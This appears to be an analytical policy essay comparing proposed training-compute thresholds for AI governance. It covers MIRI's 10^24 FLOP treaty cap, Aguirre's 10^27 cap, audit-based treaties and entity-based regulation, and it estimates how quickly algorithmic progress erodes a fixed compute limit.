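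MIRI calls the result a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist before the agreement. It is also betting that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would inspect, would stay too weak even if someone used methods developed in secret after the agreement had banned such research.

Researchers outside MIRI have made more limited versions of the case. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a threshold below the leading models as the most cautious option, but says it may create unnecessary burdens. It warns that models at the frontier may already have dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Heim and Koessler were still somewhat uncertain about models just below the frontier, which they then placed at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. They thought a threshold in that range could be warranted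 in future if society adapted too slowly to more capable AI. Both publications treat compute mainly as a first filter, so their caution about these models is not support for a ban.

### Two ways for a rule to come too late

Advocates who say that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes effect too late may mean that the number is too high. If danger begins at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a dangerous model without coming under the rule. A threshold at or below that level would cover the model.

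They may also mean that the duty begins too late in development. Suppose danger begins at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 would cover the model, but the developer would publish its transparency report at release, when the model already existed. Lowering the law's threshold to 10^24 would cover many more models but still not stop anyone from training this one. Requiring approval before training could stop it, even with the threshold left at 10^26.

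Someone who objects only to the timing of current duties can support licences at 10^26 FLOP and has no reason to want a lower threshold. Whether that threshold is too high depends on how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous system, which nobody knows. The timing is easier to establish because it is written in the statute. The MIRI agreement addresses both problems by combining a low threshold with advance approval.

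Miotti's *Taking control* would put the burden of proof on developers. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to show in advance that the risk of extinction is acceptably small, much as nuclear operators must meet numerical safety limits. Above the cap, only a single international research body could train models. Miotti admits that experts do not know how to demonstrate such safety. A regulator that insisted on proof would therefore in effect impose a ban, as under PauseAI's condition, but one that could approve projects on its own judgement could still allow harmless ones.

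The level of the cap matters even when officials can stop a run in progress. Miotti's proposal would require states to practise halting a run "before or immediately after" it crosses the cap. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a run halted at that point would already have produced a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If models become dangerous below that level, the halt would come too late, however quickly officials acted.

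### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows what uncertainty does and does not imply for the choice of a line. Suppose that the danger point, the compute at which a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^23 and 10^29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Each of the six tenfold steps in that range then has a one-in-six chance of containing it. For a line at 10^L, where L is between 23 and 29, the chance that danger begins below the line is:

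P = (L − 23) / 6

No research supports this range, and a different one gives different results. The last column of the table starts the range at 10^20 instead.

| Line (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below it, range 10^23 to 10^29 | Same, range 10^20 to 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 50% | 67% |
| 10^25 | 33% | 56% |
| 10^24 | 17% | 44% |
| 10^23 | 0% | 33% |
| 10^22 | 0% | 22% |
| 10^21 | 0% | 11% |
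| 10^20 | 0% | 0% |

A catastrophe would also require someone to train a dangerous model below the compute threshold, and that model to cause the harm people fear, so these figures are not the chances of a catastrophe.

A lower line also means giving up useful models. Suppose for simplicity that a danger point below the line always leads to a catastrophe, that everyone obeys the line, and that a catastrophe destroys 600 units of value. With the first range, each tenfold reduction in the line lowers the expected harm by 100 units. If moving the line from 10^26 to 10^25 loses 5 units of benefit, moving it to 10^24 loses another 20, and moving it to 10^23 loses another 150, the best choice is 10^24, because the last step loses more benefit than the expected harm it prevents.

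If the catastrophe does 6,000 units of harm instead, each step down avoids 1,000, and the best line is 10^23. It is no lower only because the assumed range ends there. With the range that begins at 10^20, each step would avoid about 667 units, and the best line would keep falling until the benefits lost in a single step exceeded that. People who count extinction as the loss of all future generations put the harm far higher, so for them almost any possible danger point could justify a lower line.

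Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine how low the threshold should be. Choosing 10^24 FLOP over 10^21 requires evidence that small models are safe, an estimate of what would be lost by banning them, or a practical reason why a lower threshold would not work.

### Why not 10^20 FLOP?

A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post raised this problem. The commenter thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 chip could perform in about 27 hours, and argued that a plan should not depend on a limit that low because no authority could realistically enforce it.

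The drafters have published reasons for not setting the limit lower. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with 10^22 FLOP "have so far appeared to be innocuous", although better methods could change that. They and MIRI also want hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing to be able to work without accidentally breaking the rules. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor even clusters of 16 H100 chips, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP would require them to monitor single chips.

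The difficulty of enforcement can explain why the drafters did not set a lower line, but not why they chose 10^24. MIRI says that it did not give ease of monitoring much priority, and that doing so would favour a higher line, because a run on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one on 1,000.

The safety record of small models also does not justify choosing 10^24 FLOP over a higher cap. If models trained with 10^22 FLOP count as safe because they have shown no visible danger, then much larger models also count as safe on MIRI's own view of the leading models. Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, came out before the MIRI agreement. If MIRI was right that the leading models were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for a cap, then models trained with 2025 methods become dangerous only above that figure. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would then have been low enough in 2025, as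 would one of 10^24. MIRI can reply that tests might have missed dangers in the leading models, but they might also have missed dangers in small ones.

The case for the lower cap therefore depends mainly on how far better methods could reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose, again for illustration, that with 2025 methods this threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 × 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. If methods became 100 times more efficient, the range would fall to between 5 × 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The chance that a dangerous model could be trained below the cap would then be 57 percent for a cap of 10^26, 13 percent for 10^25 and zero for 10^24. If methods became 1,000 times more efficient, the chance would be 13 percent even for a cap of 10^24.

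In the LessWrong discussion, another reader suggested that the thresholds in current law came from political feasibility rather than safety analysis. A member of the MIRI team agreed and replied that the post had focused on safety. That description fits the decision to go below the frontier, which follows from the drafters' beliefs about irreversible danger and improving methods. But 10^24 is a compromise. The drafters accepted less protection to keep useful AI available, and they have not calculated how large the safety margin needs to be, so someone who accepts all five steps of their argument could still choose 10^25.

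The lower cap would remain effective through more algorithmic progress. To match a model trained with Grok 4's compute, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need methods about 500 times more efficient than those of 2025, and one limited to 10^25 would need methods about 50 times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would rise three- to ninefold during the one or two years that MIRI allows for negotiations, reducing the margin under either cap. Finke points out that even a compute limit below the level developers commonly use would not pause AI development by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

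## How algorithmic progress erodes a fixed line

A compute threshold stays where legislators put it, but developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. This is the advocates' second argument for a low line. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r every year. A capability that takes C FLOP today then comes within reach of a developer who may use only L FLOP after t years:

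t = ln(C / L) / ln(r)

Algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by some factor r each year. If r is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years (ln(100) / ln(3)). If r is 60, the same fall takes a little over 13 months. Published estimates of r span that range, partly because researchers did not all measure the same thing.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

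The early estimates came from image recognition. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites one from 2020 in which efficiency doubled every 16 months (a factor of 1.7 per year) and a less certain one from 2022 in which it doubled about every nine months (2.5 per year).

The factor of 3 that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by someone who worked on several such studies, uses updated data and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for this estimate. It also reports the researcher Parker Whitfill's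 objection that the study falsely assumed all developers at a given date had equally good methods, which could bias the result in either direction. Progress might have been as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a measure that works for weak and strong models alike, since a test hard enough for today's best models gives older ones a score of zero. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that a model's capability on this scale depends on its training compute F as follows:

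capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, had enough published results, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

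By these figures, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale as compute grew, and would still have gained about 0.3 at constant compute. Under a fixed compute limit, progress would therefore continue at more than half its recent rate. GPT-5 is about one unit above the original GPT-4. Better methods and data alone would close a gap of that size in roughly three and a half years, though the uncertainty in k means it could take anywhere from two to ten.

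MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. It takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. MIRI repeated this for a series of scores, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The median rate was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by MIRI's judgement of each line was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

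Each line runs through at most eight models, and the individual factors range from 2 to about 30,000. In one case, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band about a week later with far less compute, even though training methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, called the method unreliable in comments on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post. He suspected that the high figures came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their level of ability. He withdrew this point when a new calculation without those two models still gave a median of 16 and an average of 44. He still thought the numbers were too high, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and newer models use more compute when they answer. But he agreed that 3 is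 too low for this kind of progress.

MIRI's and Shah's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Both predicted how far the compute needed to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall by 29 September 2026, a year after the model came out. MIRI predicted a 20-fold fall and Shah about a 13-fold one. MIRI's overall guess was also a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

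Epoch AI's review estimates a factor of about 10 for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The review acknowledges that this estimate might change from one day to the next. Some of its more direct evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same training compute. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5.

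### Catching up and reaching something new

MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than reaching a new capability because followers know that the goal is achievable, may have learned some of the leader's methods, and can use the leader's model to write training data. The rate of progress towards new capabilities is harder to measure because researchers would need to know how well a much larger model would have performed with older methods. Nobody trained that model, so they extrapolate from small ones.

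Developers cannot copy a superintelligence, because none has been built. Epoch AI notes that if the largest existing models took 10^25 FLOP to train, imitating them reduces the compute needed to match them but does not produce more capable models. A developer working under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could therefore approach the level of today's best models at roughly the catch-up rate. Progress beyond that level would depend on the frontier rate, which is probably slower. Factors of 16 to 60 are therefore a poor guide to how soon a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a superintelligence.

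They are more relevant to what happens after someone has trained a dangerous model. If the first such model took 10^27 FLOP and the compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 16 a year, others could reproduce it with 10^24 FLOP after two and a half years. This supports the advocates' claim that limits must come before the first such model.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The estimates above assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues say they made this assumption because they lacked the data to test it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the question by training small language models with and without well-known innovations and measuring how much more compute the older designs needed for the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than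 a factor of two, and those tested on small models together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older network called an LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 at one level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. The total improvement at that scale between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this came from two changes that help more in larger runs: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

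Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from companies getting more out of two old inventions by spending more on compute. A cap would stop that spending from growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, a fixed line would erode more slowly once everyone had to obey it than it did while the largest runs were growing fourfold a year.

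The slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale may not offer a treaty drafter much comfort. It concerns runs of around 10^16 FLOP, a hundred million times smaller than the proposed cap, and does not show that methods improve more slowly at 10^24 than at 10^26. Epoch AI also objects that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP or below, so the results for large runs are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

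The experiments also did not test better training data, which could keep improving under a cap. Epoch AI's review attributes many of the recent gains to data. A factor of 10 a year would mean about a millionfold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, far more than the changes in design seem able to explain. The review also notes that capabilities have recently risen without much growth in training compute.

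### How many years a line lasts

The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming that the rate stays constant.

| Yearly factor r | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 | Years until 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | 3.1 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
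| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median for catch-up | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI's interval for efficiency gains runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24 after 6.6 years at the low end, or 1.2 years at the high end. The rate could also change abruptly if AI systems took over AI research. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks a shortage of compute would probably restrain such an acceleration, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, which would cut the compute needed for that capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^21.

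The same arithmetic is an argument against low lines. A government that chooses 10^24 FLOP over 10^26 gains the number of years in the 10^24 column, which is a little over four if efficiency triples each year. After that, the lower line allows what the higher one would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary. After only ten years at that rate, methods would be about 59,000 times as efficient as today's. A permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP today, more than a hundred times Grok 4's estimated training compute. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which no inspector would look at, would be equivalent to slightly more than Grok 4's.

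A few years' delay might still be valuable, for example if safety researchers used it well. But a low limit can't stay effective for decades unless the authorities also slow algorithmic progress or keep lowering the limit.

### Gains that a training limit does not count

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers who report the training compute for a distilled model usually leave out the teacher's. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their main estimate. MIRI thinks that was a mistake if the aim is to measure catch-up, because developers will use existing models to train new ones unless something prevents them.

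The MIRI agreement counts only processes that change a model's parameters. The limit therefore excludes the compute a teacher model uses to generate training data, even if the teacher is an existing model far above the cap. Inspectors would have some control over runs above 10^22 FLOP, because they could examine the data and the list of approved methods covers data generation. Neither check would apply to smaller runs. Treaty drafters could count the generation of synthetic data, as the EU's Recital 111 does. PauseAI's criterion of expected capabilities could also cover a strong distilled model, if officials recognised in advance how strong it would be.

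The MIRI agreement does limit post-training compute, but not how much that compute improves a model. Epoch AI's review includes an estimate that the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests as much as if their training compute had increased about tenfold. If a developer could fit such training within the permitted 10^23 FLOP, a model with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training could do as well on those tests as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP but without reasoning training. The published estimates of r capture little of this improvement because companies rarely disclose their post-training compute.

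A developer can also improve results without further training by having a finished model use more compute on each answer, which does not count toward a training total. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, used about a tenth of the training compute of the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperforms it. But it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

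The MIRI agreement's definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes techniques, such as prompting, that don't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary, and that OpenAI's first reasoning models were an early sign that this was changing. They chose to control training because controls on inference would be more invasive, and they believe the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. In the meantime, the cost of inference may offer little protection. MIRI's post on catch-up cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, which a criminal group could easily afford.

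### Banning research and listing permitted techniques

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute will not work without a limit on research. They give three reasons. First, if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the chip clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink until ordinary computers became dangerous. Second, sudden advances would give little warning. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its advantage at 10- to 50-fold in large runs. Third, someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, the approach behind current models.

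Article VIII of the MIRI agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required;
- methods for spreading training across many sites so that it can take place outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits in other ways;
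- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would remain legal if it does not advance general abilities. Each country would enforce the ban through its own laws. According to the proposal, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

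The list of approved techniques is a second safeguard. It covers model architecture, optimizers, tokenization, data selection and post-training methods. In MIRI's account, the list would probably contain methods that existed before the agreement, so an unlisted method in code submitted for approval would be evidence of forbidden research. Laboratories would also have much less incentive to make secret discoveries, since they could not use them in approved runs.

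These rules would restrict academic freedom more than a compute cap would. A university group that never trains a large model could still break the law by publishing a better algorithm. Researchers often can't tell in advance how broadly a result will apply, and the boundary between general and applied work is unclear. An improved training algorithm for medical scans might work equally well for language models. The restriction on chip manufacturing could also affect industries outside AI, since factories use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips.

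Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary to prevent superintelligence because limiting compute alone would not stop algorithmic progress. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow enough to have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They suggest joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards, and point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. They consider the alternative worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will not persuade someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, because they would see the restrictions as giving up some freedom for protection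 against an unlikely danger.

The nuclear precedent is also weak on enforcement, because building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, while much research on training methods takes very little equipment. The models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had at most 29 million parameters. By Epoch AI's account, their experiments used up to 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 chip at full speed could perform in about 17 minutes. They were measuring known techniques, but someone could use a similar set-up to test new ones. They also cite an estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. Researchers could see the value of an invention of similar importance in a run a thousand times smaller than the smallest that inspectors would review.

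Small experiments are not always enough, though. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues say that a valuable method may look unimpressive until someone tries it with more compute. A secret research group would often need larger tests to know what it had found, and the compute limits and the list of approved techniques would restrict those tests. The ban would probably slow research substantially without stopping it.

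Enforcement would also become harder over time. The proposal relies on there being few capable researchers, but MIRI warns that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread. Governments would then have to monitor existing models as well as scientists.

### Lowering the line on a schedule

A government that did not want to restrict research could lower the threshold each year instead. To keep the permitted capability constant, it would divide the limit by r annually:

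L(t) = L(0) / r^t

With r set at 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after 4.2 years. None of the four proposals contains such a schedule. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China can block a permanent reduction. A schedule would make reduction the default, so a government that wanted to delay it would need the other's consent.

The drafters would have to choose r in advance, and any error would compound every year. If the schedule assumed that methods improve by a factor of 3 each year and the true factor was 6, the permitted capability, measured in today's compute, would double annually and reach 32 times the original level after five years. If the schedule assumed 10 and the true factor was 3, the effective limit would become about 400 times stricter over the same period. Even an accurate average would not protect against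 a sudden advance like the transformer.

A falling cap would also cause a problem under Miotti's ban on possession, because a model trained legally one year could become illegal to keep the next unless the states exempted it. The other drafts avoid this by restricting training instead. But on any schedule, the cap would eventually fall to the level of everyday computing. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that fell by a factor of 3 a year would reach 10^20 in 8.4 years, which is about what one H100 can do in a day. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable, which is one reason they prefer to restrict research.

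A threshold meant to identify only the most advanced models has to rise as their training compute grows, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's. A cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as methods improve, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

Officials could instead adjust the cap after measuring progress. Under the MIRI agreement, the Technical Body's tests of newly trained models would help it notice improvements made despite the research ban. If this year's models at 10^23 FLOP matched last year's at 3 × 10^23, the Technical Body would have grounds to propose a threefold cut. This avoids guessing the rate of progress, but officials get the evidence only after someone has trained the better models, so the cap would need enough margin to cover any progress between rounds of tests.

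## The case for higher lines or different triggers

A cap of 10^24 FLOP needs a research ban or regular reductions to stay effective, and training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Some people who also want to prevent superintelligence would set the cap a thousand times higher and use other rules below it. Others would use compute only to choose which models officials examine, or would regulate companies instead of models.

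### A cap at 10^27 FLOP

In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on how to stop the race to superintelligence. Its policy chapter, "How to not build AGI", proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s when the system runs. Developers would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

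Aguirre separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. He wants to prohibit superintelligence, and thinks a worldwide prohibition needs a simple rule that outsiders can check. He would manage artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level ability. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out the duties for each combination:

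| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a permanent off switch |
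| Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so under his scheme a company could repeat GPT-4's training run after registering it, while the MIRI agreement would ban that run. For stronger systems, officials would have to predict before training whether a model will have all three properties. PauseAI's criterion of expected capabilities has the same difficulty.

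Developers of AGI would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst negligence. Aguirre hopes this would deter companies while legislators write regulation, which takes longer. Models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps would face ordinary liability instead. If that threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not face strict liability.

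Aguirre chose a high cap, 10^27 FLOP, partly because it affects few companies. One firm makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips, so he thinks a handful of large companies could verify compliance. The chips could report how much computation they perform and stop when a permit runs out, without giving inspectors access to models or data. When he wrote, no developer had used as much as 10^27 FLOP. If compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's estimated level, the largest training runs would have reached the cap around January 2026, so a government that adopted it now might already block the next generation of models.

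### Counting everything behind an answer

Aguirre's count also includes much more than MIRI's. It covers every computation that could have changed a given output of the AI system, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another model produced some of the training data, Keep the Future Human adds that model's compute too, and so on back through earlier models. The count goes back no further than the point where a human significantly changed the input.

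Aguirre's way of counting closes some gaps in MIRI's definition of a training run. Suppose a developer spends 10^23 FLOP on a small model that learns from the outputs of a model as large as Grok 4. MIRI would count 10^23, while Aguirre would count slightly more than 5 × 10^26. If the small model learned from two separately trained models of that size, the total would exceed his cap. He also adds up successive rounds of post-training. But he leaves out trial models that people discard on their own judgement, while the MIRI agreement counts large searches for good training settings.

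The method would be hard to apply to text from the internet. A developer would need to know which web pages a chatbot had written, which chatbot it was, and whether a person had edited the text enough that it no longer counted as the chatbot's. Aguirre wants a standards body to settle such details and would accept good-faith estimates at first.

His second limit covers inference, which the MIRI agreement does not restrict. It would allow about 100,000 H100 chips to run at full speed as one connected system. A model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needs roughly 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so such a system could generate about 1.35 billion tokens a second, enough for a million cooperating copies each generating more than a thousand tokens a second. Running at full speed, the system would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days. The chapter applies the total cap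 to everything that goes into an output, so a group of AI agents working without significant human input would have to stop by then.

Aguirre must believe that a runaway superintelligence would need more compute than these limits allow, and that liability and licensing can contain the dangerous systems below them. MIRI thinks nobody knows enough about the compute needed to rely on the limits, and its argument about containment is a reason to doubt that liability and licensing would suffice. Fines and prison sentences also can't remedy a catastrophe that leaves no courts to impose them.

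Aguirre concedes much of this. He writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is "quite low", and that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks. He expects better algorithms to require a lower cap, which an international agency could impose. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, under which a single international body would carry out all frontier development. But Aguirre thinks that plan would take even more political will than his own. His disagreement with the low-cap proposals is therefore partly about what governments would accept.

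### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler object to any cap that relies on compute alone, though they would object less to Aguirre's than to MIRI's. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties that regulators can lift, and that burdensome, irreversible ones should depend on better measures. Other things being equal, they want stricter rules to have higher thresholds. The MIRI agreement does the opposite by banning training above a threshold lower than the one at which EU law requires evaluations.

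They reason that compute is three steps away from risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually means greater capabilities, and greater capabilities usually mean greater risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and a FLOP count doesn't measure either.

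Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with the screening levels that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses for contaminants. A concentration above the level leads to a fuller risk assessment, which then informs the response. They have fewer reservations about basing the response directly on compute when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. By that standard, a ban at 10^27 FLOP is easier to defend than one at 10^24.

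They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute. In July 2025 that threshold would have been about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the estimate for Grok 4. It would rise as the largest models grew, so it could serve as a filter but not as a cap.

The filter is the mainstream position in academic work on thresholds, but the matter is not settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) drew on experts' responses to 98 statements and a public consultation. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, but disagreed about the role of training compute.

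MIRI's objection about timing applies to any rule that relies on evaluations, though a regulator could reduce the problem by requiring tests during training.

### Audits with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" built around such tests. A compute threshold would determine which models need audits. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set and update the threshold. They would examine each of these models at agreed points during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure the developer paused.

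The treaty would also require audits of the developer's security and management. It contains no FLOP figure, so its supporters could choose a low threshold without banning the models above it. The review shows that low thresholds are common in such proposals. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested regulation from 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25.

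Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international laboratory because an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous there as in a company, and because governments would find it harder to defend a ban if they had exempted themselves. Miotti's *Taking control*, one of the low-cap plans, includes such an exemption, so their conditional treaty is stricter on this point.

Its weakness is that the power to pause depends on tests that the review itself describes as immature. The review cites the UK's institute, which has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model which answers hard biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts.

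The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The next requires a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would put the burden on them. Many results from today's evaluations could fall between the two. If inconclusive results led to a pause, the treaty could become almost as restrictive as a cap, but if they allowed training to continue, MIRI's fear of discovering the danger too late would still apply.

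### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes using properties of the developer, rather than the model, as the main trigger for regulation. Ball wrote it before joining the White House science office. Its sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole.

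Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, to show how a compute threshold can miss capable models. It was much smaller than o1 but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. On its own, this example could support a lower threshold. But they also worry about thresholds that cover too much, because regulators have few technical experts and would have to spread them over more companies.

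Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that lawmakers would have to keep redefining training compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and whether all later use of a model counts as training if it keeps learning after its release. They would also have to decide whether a small model should count as large if a large model invented its architecture. In that last case, Aguirre's method appears to add the large model's compute, unless a person contributed significantly to the design. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they expect American states to choose different ones and companies to exploit the differences.

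Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky when internal controls fail.

A spending trigger works only while dangerous AI is expensive to build. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a company could do hundreds a year and stay below $1 billion. If better methods made runs of that size dangerous, the rule would not cover the companies doing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier and want regulation to help the public find out how serious the risks are, while MIRI considers the same uncertainty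 a reason to stop.

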